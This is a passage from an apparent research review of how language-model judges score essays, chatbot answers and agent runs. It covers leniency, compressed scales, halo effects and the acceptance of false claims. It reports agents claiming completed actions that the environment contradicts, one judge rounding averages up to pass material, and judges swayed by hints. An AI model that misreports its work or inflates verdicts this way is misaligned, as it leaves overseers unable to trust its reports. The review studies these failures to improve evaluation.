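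To remove this effect, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one trained rater's marks and compared the judges with the other rater, whose errors were independent of the first's. All 11 judges still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets. The third set showed no compression, and on the fourth, made up of long narratives, most judges were more lenient toward the better essays than the weaker ones. Compression is therefore real on some tasks, but the Portuguese figures probably exaggerate it.

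Another planned test examined whether severity misleads teams that choose a judge by its agreement with people. Sunkavalli ranked the judges by weighted kappa, an agreement measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, then estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half and ranked the judges again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest change was .029, and chance alone could produce changes of up to .107. The test could not detect effects smaller than about .11, so it rules out only large distortions. It also did not examine whether severity distorts the ranking of the work the judges score.

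### Crowding near the top, and away from both ends

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied how 12 openly available models, all older than today's best, use a rating scale. The models scored chatbot answers one at a time, without a reference answer for comparison. Each prompt had one answer that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected. The preferred answers often averaged above 8 on a ten-point scale, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower.

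The result was many ties. On a five-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50% of pairs, lower in 7%, and the same in 43%. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27%. Most of the broken ties favored the preferred answer, but the share of pairs in the wrong order rose to 12%. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the crowding to scoring answers without a comparison, since most answers look good when read alone.

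Before it prints a score, a language model gives each possible score a probability, and these probabilities contain some of the distinctions missing from the printed scores. If a judge gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4, it will usually print 8, but the weighted average is 8.4. Girrbach and colleagues compared these averages with the printed ten-point scores on ten sets of answer pairs. Using the averages raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74% to 80% for Phi-4, but lowered it from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B, so the method needs testing on each judge.

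Scores crowd together in the same way when judges rate agents' work. In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), 25 judges scored 2,000 trajectories of customer-service agents from 0 to 1 for friendliness, clarity or success in resolving the task. The average score ranged from 0.32 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.80 for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. Every judge scored the same trajectories, so the gap must come from the judges. These averages can't show which judge was right, because nobody had established the correct scores.

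Chang and colleagues instructed the agents to perform well, passably or badly on the criterion, so the trajectories came in pairs with an intended order. In a sample of the final pairs, most human raters agreed with that order 85% of the time. Opus 5 gave the better trajectory a higher score in 85% of pairs. Qwen3-4B did so in 37% and gave both trajectories the same score in 57%. Across the 25 judges, those that gave higher average scores tended to order fewer pairs correctly (a rank correlation of −0.73).

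Chang and colleagues suggest that a harsher judge may have a longer list of expectations and so notice finer differences. The ties suggest more simply that a judge with nearly all its scores near the top has little of the scale left to use. Model size complicates both explanations, because the smaller models were also less accurate. A low average also doesn't guarantee good discrimination. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.51 and ordered 67% of pairs correctly, while GPT-5.4 nano averaged 0.63 and ordered 79% correctly.

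Crowding away from both ends of the scale is clearest in a medical task. In the Clock Drawing Test, a screening test for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock face and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on 597 drawings, spread almost evenly over the six scores. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, which matched the best image model the team had trained for the task. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 with a human score of 5.

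Errors at the ends of a scale can only go inwards, so any imperfect rater would make some inward errors. The specially trained model, which is a fairer comparison, made errors towards the centre on 26% of the drawings, against 34% for GPT-5.

GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that clinicians scored 5, and to 26 that they scored 4. It seems both to use the top score too rarely and to give it to the wrong drawings. Zhang and colleagues argue from the 26 that GPT-5 avoids extreme scores even though it can recognise extreme drawings, but a judge that gives 5s about equally often to both groups isn't telling them apart by the clinicians' standard.

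The researchers then tested two possible causes. One was that the model lacked a clear standard for each score, so they showed GPT-5 five scored drawings for every point on the scale. Its accuracy on the true 5s rose from 22% to 52%, but on the true 0s it rose only from 35% to 41%. The other was that medical language led the model to give cautious scores. When they removed that language, accuracy on the true 5s fell to 5% and the average error grew.

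### Why some studies find leniency and others severity

Three more comparisons with human raters help to explain the conflict. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1, Grok 4, Perplexity Sonar and Gemini 2.5 Pro) explained how risky different types of merchant are for a payment network, then scored the explanations out of 10. On average, their scores were 0.46 points higher than those of 26 industry experts. *PsychAgent* (2026) compares Gemini 3's ratings of AI counsellors' work with those of two human raters and finds almost no overall difference. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model rated teaching assistants' feedback on students' work lower than people did, and model-written feedback higher.

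| Work rated | Judge | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | GPT-5-mini | Equal fifths | Lenient |
| Model-written job applications | GPT-5-mini | Quality set in advance | Lenient |
| Typing workers, scored 0–100 | GPT-5-mini | Best estimate from the evidence | Accurate |
| Portuguese student essays | 12 judges | Marks from correction websites | 11 severe, 1 lenient |
| English student essays | 11 judges | Trained raters | All severe |
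| Model-written risk explanations | 5 judges | 26 experts | Lenient on average |
| AI counsellors' work | Gemini 3 | 2 human raters | Very slightly severe |
| Teaching assistants' feedback | One language model | Human raters | Severe |
| Model-written feedback | The same model | Human raters | Lenient |

Some of the conflict comes from what the judges are compared with. A judge's average can be above the midpoint of the scale and still be lower than the average people give. In the payments study, the experts' averages ran from 7.7 to 8.9 out of 10, so the judges were more generous than people who were already giving high marks. The essay judges may look severe partly because human markers grade students generously. Differences in the human standard can't explain all of the conflict, since the same human raters provided the standard for both kinds of feedback in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally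 Great*.

The choice of judge has a large effect on scores. Marks for the same Portuguese essays came out 30 points too high with one judge and 189 too low with another. Stronger models may tend to be stricter. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models answered questions and scored one another's answers, and the models whose own answers scored best tended to give the lowest scores (a correlation of −0.69). Twelve models are too few to be sure, but the result agrees with the findings for the 25 judges of customer-service agents.

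A judge's severity on one task or rubric doesn't reliably predict its severity on another. Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient judge of the Portuguese essays and Sonnet 4.6 the most severe. On the English essays, Llama was slightly harsher than Sonnet, scoring 19.1% of the scale below the trained raters, compared with 18.4% for Sonnet. Even on the same Portuguese essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones made some judges harsher and others more lenient.

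Vague standards explain part of the leniency. GPT-5-mini was lenient when given only names and accurate when given numbers, though the task changed along with the standard. A written rubric alone does not ensure accurate ratings. The essay judges had detailed official criteria, but their scores were still far from the human level. The payments judges had a description for each band of scores and were still lenient.

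Judges may also fail to apply a rule they have been given. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a language model that audited 23 packages of research material. The model correctly flagged one type of planted fault as critical in 22 cases, but did not lower the score as far as the rubric required. In 17 of the 23 packages, it also rounded the overall average up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. A clearer description of the faults would not have corrected this leniency, because the model had already found them.

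A standard can also be too narrow, which makes the judge too severe. In a case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an agent reviewing a contract found the right clause and correctly called it invalid. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a phrase from the reference answer.

The wording of the scale matters less for leniency than for crowding. Replacing grade labels with fifths changed GPT-5-mini's average by less than 0.2 of a grade when it rated executives or applications one at a time, but it removed the crowding at 3 in the typing study. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judge models differed in which scores they gave most often. Changing the order of the rubric or the labels of the scores had little effect on most models' distributions, while adding a reference answer with a score attached shifted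 them a great deal. In Sunkavalli's results, however, paraphrasing the English rubric considerably changed the order of the judges from lenient to severe, though paraphrasing the Portuguese one hardly changed it.

The type of work being judged is the explanation that best fits the results in the table. Judges were severe about human-written work (student essays and teaching assistants' feedback) and mostly lenient about model-written text. The feedback study is the strongest evidence because the same judge was severe about the teaching assistants' feedback and lenient about its own, though self-preference could also account for that difference. The AI counsellors are an exception. Gemini 3 gave one of them, TheraMind, clearly lower scores than one of the human raters did.

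The severity found on student essays is a poor guide to how judges will score worker agents, because the agents produce model-written text. Leniency is the more likely error for the billing repair, but that is an extrapolation from short written answers to a long record of code and test results.

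## Judging whole agent runs: accepting claims of success

Unlike an essay, which a judge can read in full, an agent's work is in its environment, such as a database, a set of files or a website. The judge has only a record of the run. When a customer-service agent writes that it has issued a refund, for example, the judge often can't check the company's database to confirm it.

The record is also long, and the worker agent wrote much of it, including comments on what each step achieved. The judge is like a manager who learns what employees did mainly from their own weekly reports. Such a manager can rate people too highly by believing the reports, even without being generous. Unlike the manager, the judge can usually also see the raw results of the agent's actions in the trajectory, and a careful judge can compare them with the agent's account.

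### The cereal that nobody bought

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared 12 language model judges with human experts on runs by web agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL, and did tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and updating IT records. The experts, six researchers who study web agents, reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning from 1,302 runs and decided whether each run had achieved its goal.

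The comparison measured precision, the share of passed runs that had succeeded, and recall, the share of successful runs that the judge passed. A judge that accepts agents' claims of success too readily has low precision, while one that is too strict has low recall.

GPT-4o had the highest precision of any judge, at 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. Its recall was 83.1%. On one set of tasks, Qwen2.5-VL's success rate was 52.6% by GPT-4o's judgments but 33.3% by the experts'. The fixed rules that came with the tasks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%, so they rejected more than four in ten successful runs. One rule rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent had given a full sentence instead of just the park's name.

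These scores are out of date, but the individual mistakes show how a judge comes to accept a false claim. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found it, put it in the cart and stopped. The judge wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal, although the recorded actions included no purchase. In another run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter and never succeeded. It wrote that it had, and the judge repeated the claim.

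A third mistake had a different cause. The user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page, and the agent opened the second product in the first row. In its reasoning, the agent described this as the right item, and the judge, which had no screenshot, accepted the description.

The experts' labels aren't perfect either. When two of them labelled the same runs, they agreed on 89.3%. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a recheck in which another expert disputed 8 of 30 sampled successes. In one, the task was to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent had chosen an item with a mobile screenshot.

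### Newer judges fail many good runs

Subramanian's *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) tested newer judges on 292 of the same runs: GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The experts had counted 92 of these runs as successes and 200 as failures. The judges' precision was 77% to 89%, higher than any judge's in 2025, but their recall was only 35% to 65%. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

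| Judge's verdict | Experts: succeeded | Experts: failed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 passes | 50 | 6 |
| Opus 5.5 fails | 42 | 194 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning passes | 60 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning fails | 32 | 186 |

Opus 5.5's precision is 89% (50/56) and its recall is 54% (50/92). It looks severe because it would report a success rate of 19% for agents that succeeded 32% of the time, but it also passed six failed runs. A team that trained an agent on the runs Opus passed would include those six and discard 42 successful runs. Lowering the pass mark would recover some of the 42 but would probably let in more failed runs.

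Results for Kev-4B, a small model that outputs probabilities instead of text, show why the pass mark has to be considered separately. With the mark set at a 50% probability of success, Kev-4B passed 88% of the good runs with 65% precision, and it beat all the larger judges on a score that combines recall and precision. Subramanian then raised the mark until Kev-4B was about as precise as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Kev-4B's recall fell from 88% to 29%, less than half of GPT-5.6's. Kev-4B had been more lenient than GPT-5.6 and was also worse at telling good runs from bad ones.

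Subramanian's results may partly reflect how the judges were tested, so they don't show that judges in general became strict between 2025 and 2026. The judges saw no screenshots, although nearly a third of the runs came from tasks that depend on images. The prompt also cut the final page's text at 12,000 characters and the agent's reasoning at 400 characters per step. A judge may fail a run simply because it can't find proof of success. And if many of the runs that experts marked as successes are as doubtful as the recheck suggests, Opus was right to fail some of these "good" runs.

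### Claims that the database contradicts

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies "false success", in which an agent claims success but the environment shows otherwise. The first set of runs came from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. After each run, a program checks whether the environment ended in the required state. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if the agent's last message claimed a completed action and didn't also admit failure or hand the customer to someone else. Advani used word patterns to classify the runs, and human checkers agreed with the results on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

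The second set came from AppWorld, where agents do errands in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. At the end, the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database, and automatic tests check what the agent actually changed. Neither the claim nor the result therefore depends on how anyone interprets the agent's wording.

On tau2-bench, eight models (including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. False successes accounted for 616 of these failures, or 36% of failures and 6% of all runs. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action must have worked instead of checking. False successes made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Telecoms was the only such setting, so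 these results can't establish that the customer's checks caused the lower share.

On AppWorld, Advani looked only at agent designs that sometimes admitted failure. In 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit report, the agent reported success. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

Five judges then read a sample of the tau2-bench runs: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Advani measured the chance that a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. This measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The best result was 0.64, from Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed. Sonnet scored 0.63 when given the full task specification.

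A simple classifier did much better, scoring about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It was trained on labelled examples to detect false success from the words and word pairs in a run. Advani also calculated that if staff checked the most suspicious 10% of runs by hand, they would catch 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge.

The second comparison exaggerates the gap. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test but nearly half of those in the judge's. When nearly half the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge could catch only about 21% of them in the most suspicious tenth of runs. AUROC is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier still scores clearly higher on it.

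The classifier also has limits. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.67. Half of the runs in the tenth it rated most suspicious were false alarms. It was also trained on labelled examples of this failure, which the judges did not have.

The judges' best score on AppWorld was 0.54, but this is weak evidence against them. They had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and every run in that sample had failed. A judge that correctly answered no every time could not have distinguished the runs where the agent falsely claimed success from those where it didn't.

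Opus 5.5 scored 0.93 on the same measure in Subramanian's test. It is newer than Advani's judges, but the runs also differed. The failed runs in Subramanian's test included agents that had plainly got stuck, while Advani compared real successes only with failed runs in which the agent claimed success. A judge can therefore score well overall and still be poor at catching the failures that a team is least likely to notice itself.

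### Is the confident message to blame?

Advani argues that judges treat confident closing language as proof that the work is done. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges scored runs with confident endings 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs in which the agent admitted failure. But an agent that admits failure makes the judge's task easy, so the gap doesn't prove that confidence misled the judges. Removing the last message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64 and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's.

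*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether an agent's final message affects judges' verdicts. The judges read a report of a software fault and a coding agent's patch, the code changes meant to fix it. They saw some patches alone, some with the agent's own final message, and some with a message the same agent had written about a different fault. Adding the agent's own message changed the share of failed patches that judges accepted by −1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

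The billing agent's tidy message may therefore matter less than it seems, provided the judge can read the code. Li's result doesn't rule out that such a message affects ratings when the judge has little other evidence, as in a long customer-service conversation, or that the agent's comments during the run affect them.

The judges accepted many bad patches that came with no message. Li used patches from 35 versions of one coding agent for 250 real software faults and checked the judges' verdicts against the projects' own tests. For the typical version, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted 66% of the patches that failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. Li also had judges rate 1,240 customer-service conversations by two older agents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and checked those ratings against the final state of the database.

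| Judge | Bad patches passed | Good patches failed | Bad conversations passed | Good conversations failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 13% | 57% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 22% | 7% | 79% |

Tests can be wrong too. GPT-5.5, which saw the projects' own fixes, reviewed a sample of patches that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted. It agreed with the judges on 23% of them. Correcting for such disputes lowered the average rates of false acceptance by only two to four percentage points.

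GPT-6 Sol was far too lenient on code and far too strict on conversations. Li traced part of the strictness to a rule in the company policy that forbade agents to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation, but the database check did not test for it. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of its explanations for failing Claude's successful runs. The prompt had asked whether the agent followed the policy, so on those runs GPT-6 Sol was arguably applying its instructions correctly and measuring something different from the database check.

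This reversed the ranking of the two agents on the retail tasks. GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude's by the database check but 18 points higher by GPT-6 Sol's verdicts.

Li also found that judges accepted more failures from stronger agents. Across the 35 versions of the coding agent, the correlation between an agent's success rate and how often judges accepted its failures averaged 0.82, even after Li compared patches for the same fault. In the AgentRewardBench runs, judges likewise accepted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures more often than Llama 3.3's. Better agents presumably make subtler mistakes, so as agents improve, their remaining failures may be harder for the same judge to catch.

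### Leniency or missed evidence

A judge that passes the billing repair may be lenient, having detected that the code fails on 29 February but treated one bad date a leap year as acceptable. Or it may have missed the evidence, because it overlooked the line in the record that shows the fault or because the record contains no such line. A stricter pass mark can correct leniency, but it won't help a judge find a fault it missed.

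A judge's explanation can help show whether it was mistaken or lenient. The judge that described the cereal as purchased was wrong about what happened in the run. The judge in *The Last Human-Written Paper* was lenient, because it identified the planted faults but deducted too little for them. Explanations are not conclusive, since a model can write a plausible reason that did not affect its verdict.

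Changing what the judge can see is a stronger test. *VeriCUA* (2026) includes a run in which the user wanted one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two ordinary judges passed the run, but a system that read the device's stored files found the extra clips. In another run, the agent queued media in the right order, but both ordinary judges failed it because the correct order was visible only in the app's database. Missing evidence made the same judges look lenient in one run and severe in the other. *AJ-Bench* (2026) compares judges that can use tools to inspect the environment with judges that only read the record. The tools improved F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, by 0.13 on average.

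Judges can also overlook evidence in the record. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on 931 runs by phone agents, then examined the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of these 48 runs were successes that it had marked as failures. The most common cause was relying on the last screenshot and missing proof of success earlier in the run. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that it had marked as successes. In 27 cases the judge had missed a condition, such as a requirement to choose the nearest car park, and in another 27 it had accepted partly finished work. Only the last group might reflect leniency, and only if the judge noticed that the work was unfinished.

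A researcher can control the evidence completely by planting a fault in a good run. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes planted faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the reply could not detect them. A judge that saw every step but was asked to assess the reply separated the faulty runs from the clean ones with a score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect. When it was asked to check each step, it scored 1.00. A judge's accuracy can therefore depend on what it is asked to check as well as on what it sees.

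*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes planted faults to test judges for three errors specific to agents. The software repeats some steps of a correct run to test whether the judge prefers longer runs. It inserts a call to a nonexistent tool to test whether the judge notices invented tools, and it changes a value the agent passed to a tool, such as a flight date, to test whether the judge notices wrong arguments. The judge chooses between the two versions in each pair and sees them in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first doesn't distort the result.

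KC has published no results for agent runs, so how often judges make these errors is unknown. The only experiment used short texts and one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. That judge preferred a text padded with repeated sentences 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi. If judges have the same bias when rating agents, the billing agent's twelve unnecessary test runs could raise its correctness score when they should only lower its efficiency score.

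Finally, a researcher can vary the pressure on the judge while keeping the evidence the same. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes judges that could use tools to inspect the environment and whose prompts contained a hint about the verdict. One hint, from someone who admitted to only skimming the run, suggested that the agent might have failed. It reversed about one in ten of the previously correct verdicts. The judges still collected the right evidence but reinterpreted it to fit the hint, so better access to the environment would not correct this error. A judge could run the billing code for 29 February, see the wrong date and still pass the repair because someone had suggested that it worked.

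## Halo: when one impression colours every score

If a clear closing message leads the judge to give the billing repair high scores for correctness, efficiency and communication, the company cannot tell from those scores that the agent wastes time on tests. Using them as training rewards would encourage the waste.

### Three explanations for halo in people

Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994), in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, describe three ways halo error could arise in human ratings. In the general impression model, the rater's overall opinion of the worker shifts every score. In the salient dimension model, one striking trait shifts the scores for the others, as when a clear message raises the score for correctness. In the inadequate discrimination model, the rater doesn't distinguish between the traits, and might treat correctness and efficiency as one question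 about whether the agent did well.

In a related study the same year, Lance, LaPointe and S. A. Fisicaro found that the general impression model accounted for halo error better than the other two. They also suggested that the best model might depend on the setting in which people rate, a question Lance and colleagues then studied.

The models predict different effects when the work changes. Suppose the billing agent's closing message becomes clumsy while its code stays the same. Under the general impression model, all three scores fall if the message lowers the rater's opinion of the agent, and a new fault in the code would also lower all three. If communication is the salient trait, a clumsy message lowers the other scores too, but a fault in the code doesn't change the communication score. A rater who confuses correctness with efficiency would lower only the communication score for the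 clumsy message, and would lower both the correctness and efficiency scores for the fault.

### When one score follows another

Any of the three could have a counterpart in a language model. A judge that scores the whole rubric in one answer also has a fourth route to halo, because each score becomes part of the text from which it generates the next. If it scores correctness (c), then efficiency (e), then communication (m), the probability of a particular set of scores is:

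P(c, e, m | record) = P(c | record) × P(e | record, c) × P(m | record, c, e)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the judge is equally likely to print a 3 or a 5 for correctness and happens to print the 5. It then scores efficiency after having already rated the repair fully correct, which may make a 4 for efficiency likelier than it would have been after a 3. When developers ask for each score in a separate request, the efficiency score depends on P(e | record), and an accidental 5 for correctness can't affect it. The record can still create a general impression in every request, so separate requests block only the fourth route.

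*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) describes two tests of this route, both with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. GPT-4 scored machine-written summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order in one answer. Summaries that scored above 5 out of 10 on one trait then scored much higher on another than the rest did. The researchers call this anchoring, after people's tendency to stay too close to a number they already have in mind.

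That result alone is weak evidence, because coherent summaries are often relevant too. The second test gives stronger evidence. The researchers moved coherence from first place in the answer to second, third and fourth, and measured how well its scores correlated with those of human experts each time. The correlation was .400 in first place, then .391, .359 and .368. Only the order changed, so true halo can't explain the drop. But the drop is small, and it comes from one trait on one set of summaries.

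### Faults that spread to unrelated criteria

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, asked about only one criterion in each prompt and still found a halo effect, which therefore couldn't have come from an earlier score. They took 1,000 short texts (summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables) and damaged each in 18 ways. Each change was meant to harm one quality and leave unrelated ones intact. In one dialogue, for example, Brian thinks other brands of tablet are better than Apple, but the damaged summary says, in good English, that he thinks Apple is the best.

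Forty human annotators checked a sample to see which criteria each change should affect. When given detailed definitions, they agreed with the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

The table gives the average fall in GPT-3.5's scores, on a five-point scale, after two kinds of damage.

| Criterion in the prompt | After adding spelling mistakes | After contradicting the source |
|---|---|---|
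| Grammaticality | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Absence of contradictions | 1.22 | 3.68 |
| Coherence | 1.16 | 2.91 |
| Simplicity | 1.30 | 2.54 |

A false statement about Brian's opinion lowered the grammar score about three-quarters as much as adding misspellings to the text did. This is the strong form of halo, because the judge had the whole text, which was all it needed to assess the grammar. GPT-4, tested on a fifth of the texts, was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at leaving the others unchanged. Prometheus, a small model trained specifically for judging, hardly distinguished between the criteria.

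The pattern fits the salient dimension model fairly well. Contradictions and grammatical mistakes also lowered scores on other criteria, while putting sentences in the wrong order barely changed any score, including coherence. These results don't rule out the general impression model, though, because the judge's overall scores also fell, by 1.70 points for spelling mistakes and 3.09 for contradictions.

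The confusion was also hard to remove. When Hu and colleagues explicitly told the judges to use only the stated criterion, the improvements were slight and unstable. Asking the judges to list the relevant problems before scoring, or to check afterwards that they had kept to the criterion, had no reliable effect. The judges reacted to the same faults even when the prompt left the criterion out. This suggests that they have a default way of marking a text, which a stated criterion only adjusts.

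It is uncertain how far this applies to worker agents, because the judges were older models and the texts were short. In Li's test, the nearest experiment on agents, however, adding a coding agent's own closing message to its patch made almost no difference to how many faulty patches newer judges accepted. Those judges gave one verdict per patch, so the test covers only a message's effect on the overall verdict, but that is the effect that matters most for the billing repair.

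### Five criteria and far fewer opinions

Other researchers have studied the correlations between judges' scores on different criteria without changing the work being judged. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain such correlations. GPT-4o made 12,000 judgments of chatbot answers on each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on the same factor, with loadings of .81, .84 and .81, where 1 would mean that the factor determined the score entirely. Conciseness depended mostly on a separate factor, and safety had little to do with any of the other criteria.

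In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) used the same five criteria with four judges: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. The judges compared pairs of chatbot answers to difficult questions and gave all five scores and an overall verdict in a single response. The prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria, but the rank correlation averaged over the judges was still above .93 for most pairs of criteria.

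It is unclear how much of this is error, because nobody had established proper scores for each criterion to check against. A chatbot that answers more correctly probably does answer more completely, but a correlation of .93 between correctness and style looks too high to be all true halo.

Another of their results complicates the general impression model. If one overall opinion shaped every score, the five scores should predict the overall verdict well. They accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only about a tenth of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's when it answered without reasoning first. The opinion DeepSeek-R1-32B gave as its verdict therefore does not fully explain why its scores on the five criteria were correlated.

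Feuer and colleagues also had the criteria scored one at a time. The scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the chatbots did not, and they conclude that scoring the criteria together had not caused the problems they found. The ranking is a poor test of this, because chatbots could keep the same order even if their scores for correctness and style became much more distinct.

### The famous backer

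An impression can also come from outside the work being judged. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to read two business models as an investor would and choose the one more likely to succeed. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi backed the business model. Kazemi, a co-author of the paper, served as the unknown name. Across 20 answers for each name, Thiel's backing moved the choice by 12.7 percentage points compared with Kazemi's, and Musk's moved it by 13.2.

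This isn't a halo effect in the strict sense, though Camuffo and colleagues call it one, because the model made a single choice and didn't score separate traits that could influence each other. The choice may not even be an error, since a famous investor can bring a startup money and publicity, and a judge predicting success has some reason to count that. Asking which description was better written would have been a cleaner test, because Thiel's support can't improve the prose.

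For comparison, restructuring the question without changing its meaning shifted the same choice by 8 to 28 points, depending on the wording it was compared with. All the answers concern one pair of business models, so repeating the question 20 times shows that the shift was stable for that pair, but not whether it would occur with other pairs.

### Do judges show more halo than people?

Sunkavalli's essay audit included a planned comparison with trained human raters on residual halo. This is the correlation that remains between a rater's trait scores after the Rasch model removes the effect of each essay's general quality.

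The 12 judges' residual halo averaged .26 on the Portuguese essays, ranging from .15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Trained human raters had marked two of the English essay sets trait by trait. Their residual halo was .00 to .07 on one set and .26 on the other, which Sunkavalli pooled into a baseline of .148. The plan required the judges to exceed this baseline by more than .10, and they exceeded it by .116. Five of the 12 judges also met that requirement individually.

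But the judges had marked Portuguese essays on five competencies, while the human raters had marked English essays on other traits. After an independent reviewer objected, Sunkavalli had 11 judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed all the scores together.

| Comparison | Judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Planned: different essays and traits | .15 to .49 (mean .26) | .00 to .07 on one set, .26 on the other |
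| Same essays and traits, set 7 | .07 to .36 (median .19) | .36 and .47 |
| Same essays and traits, set 8 | .27 to .58 (median .37) | .53 and .59 |

The result reversed. No judge showed more halo on either set than the more halo-prone of the two people, and on set 7 no judge showed more than the less halo-prone person.

This is partly because halo depends on the essays and traits. In the correction websites' marks for the Portuguese essays, residual halo was .48, higher than for every judge except Nova 2 Lite. Those marks are a questionable baseline, but the figure suggests that this rubric also leads people to give similar scores across traits.

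The other reason is that the English raters' own figures rose from between .00 and .26 to between .36 and .59, although they had not changed any marks. This is probably because the Rasch model's predictions, and so the residuals, depend on whose scores are included. Suppose both human raters give an essay 5 for ideas and 5 for style, while all the judges give it 3 and 3. If only the human scores are analysed, the model predicts scores near 5 and the residuals are close to zero. When the 11 judges are added, the prediction drops towards 3, and both people's scores are now well above it on both traits. If this happens with enough essays, in either direction, the human raters appear to show a lot of halo.

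If so, the second comparison may have favoured the judges, because they outnumbered the people 11 to 2. A rater who disagrees with the majority about an essay's quality will look halo-prone even if the majority is wrong.

Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved until someone runs a same-essay comparison with rules fixed in advance. Sunkavalli also acknowledges that the audit added the extra check only after the planned comparison had gone against the judges, and that a clear result in their favour might never have prompted one.

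Earlier research on people gives reason for caution about calling any rater halo-prone. *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* reports that halo errors were moderately stable when raters saw the same people giving the same performances. Stability was very low in real ratings of teachers, where the teacher, role or semester varied. Nova 2 Lite's figure of .49 on Portuguese essays is therefore weak evidence of how it would score coding agents. Experiments like Hu and colleagues', which damage one trait and check whether scores for the others change, avoid the shifting baseline because they compare a judge with itself.

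### One request for each trait

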